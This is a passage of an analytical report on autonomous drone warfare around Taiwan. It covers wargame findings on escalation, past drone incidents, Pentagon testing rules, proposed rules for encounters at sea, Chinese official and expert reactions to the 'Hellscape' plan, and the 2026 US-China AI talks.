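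An invasion is unlikely to begin with a flash war if Taiwan keeps most of its drones in trucks and buildings until the Chinese fleet sails. The risk is greater with drone boats and underwater drones already on patrol, especially in a blockade, when Chinese vessels would be close by from the start. Altmann and Sauer also limit their argument to rivals that both have such weapons. This is probably true of China and the United States, since CNAS reports that both have made uncrewed systems a focus of their plans for ships and aircraft.

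Horowitz and colleagues describe a slower kind of pressure. Leaders who expect to lose a fast war before they understand what is happening may put their forces on higher alert or hand authority to field commanders in advance. But Horowitz and colleagues think automation could also give leaders more time. Software that sorts through sensor data could show them that no surprise attack was under way, and unarmed drones watching Chinese ports might do the same for Taiwan.

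### What happened in wargames

In a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. This is the most direct evidence for the critics' second scenario, but it comes from a single game in a study that RAND calls exploratory. The game shows that such a spiral can happen among players who are trying to manage a crisis, but gives little evidence of how often it would.

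*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a Stanford wargame in which an AI weapon misfired. The researchers divided 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president while a carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers varied what they told teams about the new weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither detail had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations. The president then used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams' next response depended on whether the researchers presented China as seeking escalation or as content with the status quo.

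If experts are no more careful with an inaccurate weapon than with an accurate one, it is risky to count on their caution. The result is tentative, because an even split puts only 24 teams on each side of the comparison, and a modest effect could go unnoticed. Every team also played the Americans, so the game left out the most important reaction, that of a Chinese leader deciding whether the deaths were an accident.

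CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran an exercise on whether agreed rules would help. Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors and helped pay for the project, describes the exercise in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. It was set in 2030, during Chinese live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. The United States sent forces to support the Philippines, and both sides deployed large numbers of autonomous systems. The players included officials, officers, scholars and staff from AI companies, and they worked in groups that started with different rules.

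The exercise suggested that the rules might fail in a full crisis, when either side could set them aside. It also gave some support to the opposing argument, that drones could steady such a crisis. Thomas Shugart, the retired submarine officer who wrote the CNAS study, came away with that view. In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), he calls drones a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, because a government can destroy an opponent's drone to make a point without killing anyone. However, clashes might become more frequent because each would seem less dangerous.

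Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested part of that idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He put national security professionals through two versions of the same crisis. An opponent shot down a drone in one version and a crewed aircraft in the other. Players who lost the drone responded with more restraint, and a separate survey experiment supported the finding.

### Drones that governments lost

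Real incidents fit Lin-Greenberg's result. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, and China returned it within a week. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it, causing the drone to crash. The United States protested but did not retaliate with force.

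In all three cases, however, somebody attacked or seized a drone. The critics worry about a drone that kills people, and there is much less precedent for that. The closest may be the 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane, which killed the Chinese pilot. The two governments settled it through diplomacy, but both aircraft had crews, and the Americans survived to give their account.

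Automated weapons have killed the wrong people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, attributes this to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Because the dead were on the Patriot crews' own side, the error led to grief and an inquiry, but the same mistake against Chinese aircraft during a standoff could escalate the crisis.

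Drone boats have failed in more basic ways. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed into the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters blamed software failures and human error. None of these drone boats was choosing targets, but one that surged forward without warning beside a Chinese cutter would still look like it was attacking.

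### Would commanders use a weapon they cannot trust?

Horowitz thinks that many warnings about military AI assume armed forces will behave foolishly. He argues that militaries want weapons that work, and that a weapon with large safety flaws does not work. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, because they want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. Horowitz, who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, points out that the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems has been a main obstacle to its adoption by American forces.

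He makes the argument mainly about nuclear weapons, and it is weaker for cheap drones. A government will spend almost anything to prevent the mistaken launch of a nuclear missile, but it buys attritable drones expecting many to fail. A commander can call a drone reliable if it usually hits a ship, even if it sometimes hits the wrong one. RAND's players also used autonomy to show resolve, which is close to deliberately limiting their own choices.

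Horowitz argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about the right amount. He sees the greatest danger when enthusiastic users deploy a system before engineers have solved its safety problems. Replicator looks worryingly like the first stage, given its short deadline and reportedly unfinished systems, although the failed tests and late deliveries may also have made buyers more cautious.

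### Testing before release

The Pentagon's main safeguard is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request operator instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

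The 2023 text also calls for realistic testing against an adversary that adapts, and for new tests after significant changes to a system. Showing that errors are rare takes many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone errs less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a single error. For a rate below one in 100,000, they need about 300,000 error-free trials, which is possible only in simulation, and a simulation contains only the situations its designers thought to include. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to cut its staff by about half, which would leave fewer people to do this work.

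A limit on time and area suits the kill box in Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan. Taiwan would remove many opportunities for error if it closed a zone to shipping, released its drones there only after an invasion fleet had entered, and shut them down after a few hours. But the directive binds only the US military, so Taiwan would have to write its own rules.

### Rules for meeting at sea

China and the United States already have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. They signed a memorandum in 2014 and added a supplement on aircraft in 2015. Both also follow, at least on paper, the multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Shugart found that the definitions in the memorandum and the code appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, for example, commanders should not shine lasers at the other side's personnel, but it does not mention blinding a drone's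 cameras or jamming its control link.

Shugart proposes closing these gaps in stages. The United States, preferably with allies, would first declare that it will apply the existing rules to its own drones. It would then ask China for small amendments, and later for a fuller agreement with shared radio frequencies, a ban on nuclear weapons aboard drones and a signal that a drone has "gone rogue". In a crisis, either side could also announce areas where its drones would operate unarmed. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the first step would require little extra work, because American engineers would probably program drones to behave that way anyway. Horowitz suggests a similar autonomous incidents agreement for sharing information, which the two governments could discuss in the AI talks they agreed to hold in 2026.

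The signal for a rogue drone would address the first scenario most directly. A warning sent before the drone hits anything would be far more convincing than an apology afterwards. But the warning would work only if the operators knew they had lost control, and jamming might hide this from them or block the warning. Beijing might also suspect that the signal was cover for a deliberate attack. A promise not to jam control links in peacetime may be more useful, since it would prevent some drones from losing contact.

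Earlier agreements of this kind have helped without preventing every clash. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions between American and Soviet ships, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. India and China had agreed to limit forces along their border before their troops fought there in 2020. CNAS suggests that these limits kept the death toll down, because the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of guns.

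Rules for drones would be harder to enforce because each side can see a drone's markings, its movements and sometimes its weapons, but not how autonomous it is. CNAS therefore recommends rules about visible behaviour, such as keeping a safe distance. Its draft would also let either government exempt its own drones at any time from every rule except the nuclear ban. Neither military would be likely to sign without that clause, but either could invoke it just as a crisis began.

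## What Chinese officials and military experts say

Whether the drones deter an invasion or help start a war depends partly on how Chinese leaders understand them. Their spokesmen have responded to the plan with insults. Chinese military analysts have been more respectful, and some have proposed ways to defeat it.

### Official replies

Beijing first responded to Admiral Paparo's interview on 26 June 2024, saying the true aim of the United States was to destroy Taiwan for its own interests, as Zhang (2024) reported in *'Hellscape' remarks send 'dangerous signal'*. Senior Colonel Wu Qian, the defence ministry's spokesman, answered a question about the plan at a news conference the next day. The forum user sunnylin01 (2024) reposted the exchange in English as *Ministry of National Defense's response to US threats and intimidation*, in which Wu said that people who clamour to turn others' homeland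 into hell "should get ready for burning in hell themselves". He added that Washington would eventually abandon Taiwan's separatists as a useless pawn, and that threats never work on China.

English versions of the reply differ in tone. In the reposted text, Wu calls the American plans "crazy and inhumane", while TASS, the Russian state news agency, has "madness in the extreme". *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a survey for the US Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute, quotes him as calling the plan's American advocates "extremely psychotic". Only this last version condemns the people rather than the plan, so its harsher wording may be partly the translator's.

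Wu talked about Taiwan's status and American motives, and did not say that autonomous weapons were dangerous or might set off a war by mistake. Later official replies were similar. After Paparo told Congress in April 2025 that the United States should build a hellscape, Zhu Fenglian of the Taiwan Affairs Office, the government body that handles relations with the island, said some Americans were hyping the idea and that this revealed their malicious intent, according to Global Times (2025). Her colleague Chen Binhua answered similar remarks the following month and again referred to turning the island into a "hell", China Daily reported. Much of this seems intended for people in Taiwan. If they come to believe that American help would destroy their island, they have less reason to prepare for it, whatever Chinese generals think of the drones.

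China's military press argued that the plan would fail. According to Easton, the PLA's flagship media outlet called the United States a "paper tiger", unable and unwilling to defend Taiwan, and suggested that the island's defenders would all be dead before American help could arrive. Chinese military media also questioned whether the United States could mass-produce drones, according to an Economist article summarised by the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 in *《經濟學人》揭台海「地獄景象」3缺口* (2026).

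The doubt about production was reasonable, because the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by its own deadline. The claim about dead defenders is a stronger objection to Paparo's version of the plan, which relies on American forces arriving, than to the version Pettyjohn and Campbell drew up for Taiwan. In their version, Taiwan's crews would hide during the bombardment.

### What the experts take seriously

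Easton found that many Chinese military experts accept the plan's central idea and see large numbers of cheap drones as one of the keys to future warfare. Some also see Hellscape as an American ploy to weaken China's determination to use force against Taiwan and make it spend heavily on defences, so that it is always reacting to the United States.

That reading is largely correct, since American supporters of the plan have openly described both aims. But officers who believe the Pentagon designed the plan to frighten them may discount what the Pentagon says about it, at least until they see the drones.

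*The U.S. Marine Corps Concept for 'Stand-In Forces'* (Yue, Wang and Li, 2026), published in an internal PLA journal, analyses an American concept in which small units would stay within range of Chinese weapons to spy on, jam and attack Chinese forces. The concept is separate from Hellscape but also uses uncrewed systems close to China. Yue and colleagues think the PLA has trouble detecting small crewed and uncrewed craft near its islands, coast and ships. They also fear that drones carrying jammers could overwhelm the PLA's information networks.

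Easton infers from the vehement official language that Communist Party authorities find the ideas behind Hellscape disquieting but are probably not convinced that the Americans have made them work. Christopher Sharman, the institute's director, was more cautious in his introduction to Easton's paper, writing that the authorities "may" find the ideas disquieting.

Sharman's caution seems right. The defence ministry would denounce an American plan to fight over Taiwan whether its generals feared the plan or thought it was a bluff, so its insults are poor evidence for either view. Technical articles are more useful, particularly those in internal journals, because their writers are trying to fix weaknesses and have less reason to impress foreigners. Still, Sharman says that some of the experts who take the drones seriously work in the defence industry. They may hope to sell the PLA a solution.

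None of these writers speaks for Xi Jinping. Xi has purged the PLA on a large scale in recent years, which may make officers reluctant to report bad news. So he could be hearing that the fleet can handle drones even if the engineers are worried about them.

The PLA's actions are another clue to Chinese thinking. It keeps testing uncrewed systems around Taiwan and has stepped up its training in drone and counter-drone warfare, according to 蕃新聞. Its commanders evidently take drones seriously, but they could have learned to do so from Ukraine and the Middle East rather than from Paparo. The Diplomat suggests that Beijing may regard Taiwan's build-up as a threat to counter before the new weapons are ready, based on an April 2025 exercise in which a Chinese carrier group came within 24 nautical miles of the island. One exercise is weak evidence for that, because China also uses exercises to put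 political pressure on Taiwan.

### Countermeasures that could widen a war

The experts in Easton's survey want Beijing to consider shipborne lasers, better intelligence, electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. Yue and colleagues also propose stationing combat forces farther from China's coast. Easton's key takeaways don't rank the options by danger, so the last column of the table is this report's inference from where each measure would take effect, not a judgment by Easton or the Chinese experts.

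| Proposed response | Source | Where it would take effect | Likely effect on the scope of a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers on ships | Easton | Around the invasion fleet | Little, since they would hit incoming drones |
| Electronic warfare | Easton; Yue and colleagues | The strait, or American networks farther away | Small in the strait, larger if it disabled satellites or command networks |
| Better intelligence and early warning | Easton; Yue and colleagues | Around Taiwan and China's near seas | Little by itself, though it could help China find launchers to strike first |
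| Forces stationed farther forward | Yue and colleagues | Beyond China's coastal waters | More encounters with American and allied forces before any war |
| Attacks on American logistics | Easton | Supply ships, depots and ports | Large, since they would kill Americans and might bring in Japan or the Philippines |

Lasers would weaken Hellscape without giving either side a new reason to strike first. The chance to attack logistics does give China one, because it could stop American drones most easily while they were still in a warehouse or a ship's hold. A strike on a depot in Okinawa would also be an attack on Japan.

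Nan Xiang, Xie Lu and Zhi Xi of the PLA Air Force also want to push the fighting outward, but for different reasons. In an article on air and missile defence that the China Maritime Studies Institute translated, they argue for stopping attackers as far from the mainland as possible. They would target tankers and early-warning aircraft, which usually carry crews. They also want the PLA to explore delegating more authority to lower levels of command. They were not writing about drones, but such delegation resembles the early handover of authority that worried Horowitz and colleagues. It would give Beijing more officers to restrain if it wanted to stop a clash from growing.

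Whether China would spare American supply lines depends partly on whether its leaders think the United States might stay out of the war. *Taming the Hegemon* (Wuthnow 2025) finds that PLA analysts have assumed for decades that American forces will intervene over Taiwan, perhaps even with strikes on the mainland. A planner who is sure of this has little to lose by attacking American depots early. But Wuthnow attributes the assumption to prudent military planning, and Xi does not have to share it. If Xi thought there was a fair chance that President Trump would stay out, bombing an American depot would ruin that chance. Large stocks of drones on Okinawa would make the decision harder, because waiting would give the Americans time to move them.

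Yue and colleagues also want the PLA to combine military, government and civilian sensors, and to develop weapons it can place underwater in advance. Both ideas could make mistakes more likely. If fishing boats and merchant ships reported to the PLA, Taiwan would have a reason to treat them as targets, although most would be harmless. Weapons already on the seabed would create the same problem as underwater drones on patrol.

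### Chinese fears of an accidental war

Chinese officials were worrying about military AI well before Hellscape. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, a 2019 study for CNAS that drew on meetings with Chinese officials, Gregory Allen reported their concern that AI would make governments more willing to attack, because they could send machines without risking their own people. Officials also feared that misunderstandings and unintended escalation would become more likely, because countries had no clear norms for using such systems. American critics of drone swarms say much the same. Allen also found enthusiasm for autonomous weapons, quoting Zeng Yi, an executive at the Chinese arms maker Norinco, who expected that no people would be fighting on future battlefields.

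On 11 March 2026, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin answered a reporter's question about accounts that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran (China Daily, 2026). He warned against giving algorithms power over life and death. He said unrestricted military AI risked "technological runaway" and could make the disaster in the film *The Terminator* a reality (Tencent News, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*). Jiang said humans must remain in charge of military AI and control all relevant weapon systems.

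This comes closer to the fear of accidental war than anything Wu said about Hellscape. It was also a convenient way to criticise the United States, and Jiang did not mention Chinese weapons. Requiring "human control" does not necessarily rule out much, either. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Chinese diplomats listed five basic characteristics of the weapons at issue. Two of them were that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. A drone boat that hunts for ships within a kill box and shuts down after a few hours lacks at least the first of these. China could therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons as the paper defined them and still build the kind that Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend for Taiwan.

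Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, raises a more technical objection in Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Jiang says that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, still have serious weaknesses in predictability, stability and security. Jiang was commenting on a dispute between Washington and the American company Anthropic, which had refused to let its model Claude control fully autonomous weapons. The warning probably matters more for software that advises commanders than for the drones, which do not need a language model to recognise a ship.

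Du Bo and Wang Chenyuan, of the PLA Navy's command college, argued in an article translated in March 2026 that China and the United States should keep their competition at sea under control through dialogue, red lines and mechanisms to prevent miscalculation. They also want American alliances to have less influence over maritime security, so their interest in stability is conditional. Even so, Shugart's proposed rules for encounters with drones might interest some people in the Chinese navy. Scholars from the two countries are also discussing the subject outside government. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author suggest what the two governments could do.

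The PLA is also building swarms. The Jiu Tian is a large jet-powered drone designed to release smaller drones in flight. The Diplomat had forecast that it would enter service in mid-2025, but it did not fly until that December. Another Chinese system, Atlas, launches swarms of small drones from trucks. According to The Diplomat, the PLA's uncrewed systems are mainly a supplement to its missiles, so China would depend less on swarms than the defenders in Hellscape would.

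The warnings may still be sincere despite these programmes. A government may fear an accident and still decide that facing American swarms without its own would be worse. But if both sides field swarms, they could react to each other in the strait, as in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, and Beijing will have helped create the danger its spokesman described.

### The talks of 2026

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The article mentions the memorandum separately, after its list of the eight.

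The American and Chinese statements on AI, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November, while China said "in" November. The version Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* also used "by". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management might make relations more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

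If a drone hit the wrong ship, an incident channel could let the government responsible explain itself within minutes. It would not make the explanation believable, and neither statement makes clear whether an "AI incident" includes a military accident. The channel also leaves out Taiwan, and Beijing has refused official contact with Taiwan's government since 2016. If a Taiwanese drone boat rammed a Chinese cutter, Washington would have to pass on Taipei's account of a weapon that American officers might know little about. This problem would be greatest under Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan, which gives all the drones to Taiwan.

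Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less specific. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but does not mention weapons or military decisions. It then reports Xi telling the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, without linking Taiwan to AI.

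Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that no written statement released after the talks records the military pledge, and that neither government has explained how it would work. In describing the pledge, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing which ship to hit. He then said that no *major* operation should begin without human involvement. An admiral who ordered 1,000 autonomous drones into the strait would satisfy the second version, even if nobody could call them back.

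The broader version would forbid the autonomous weapons that Pettyjohn and Campbell want in Hellscape's outer layer, while the narrower one would permit them, along with Chinese swarms released on a commander's order. Trump had rejected global regulation of AI at the time of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That makes the narrower version look more likely. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could put one of the versions in writing then.
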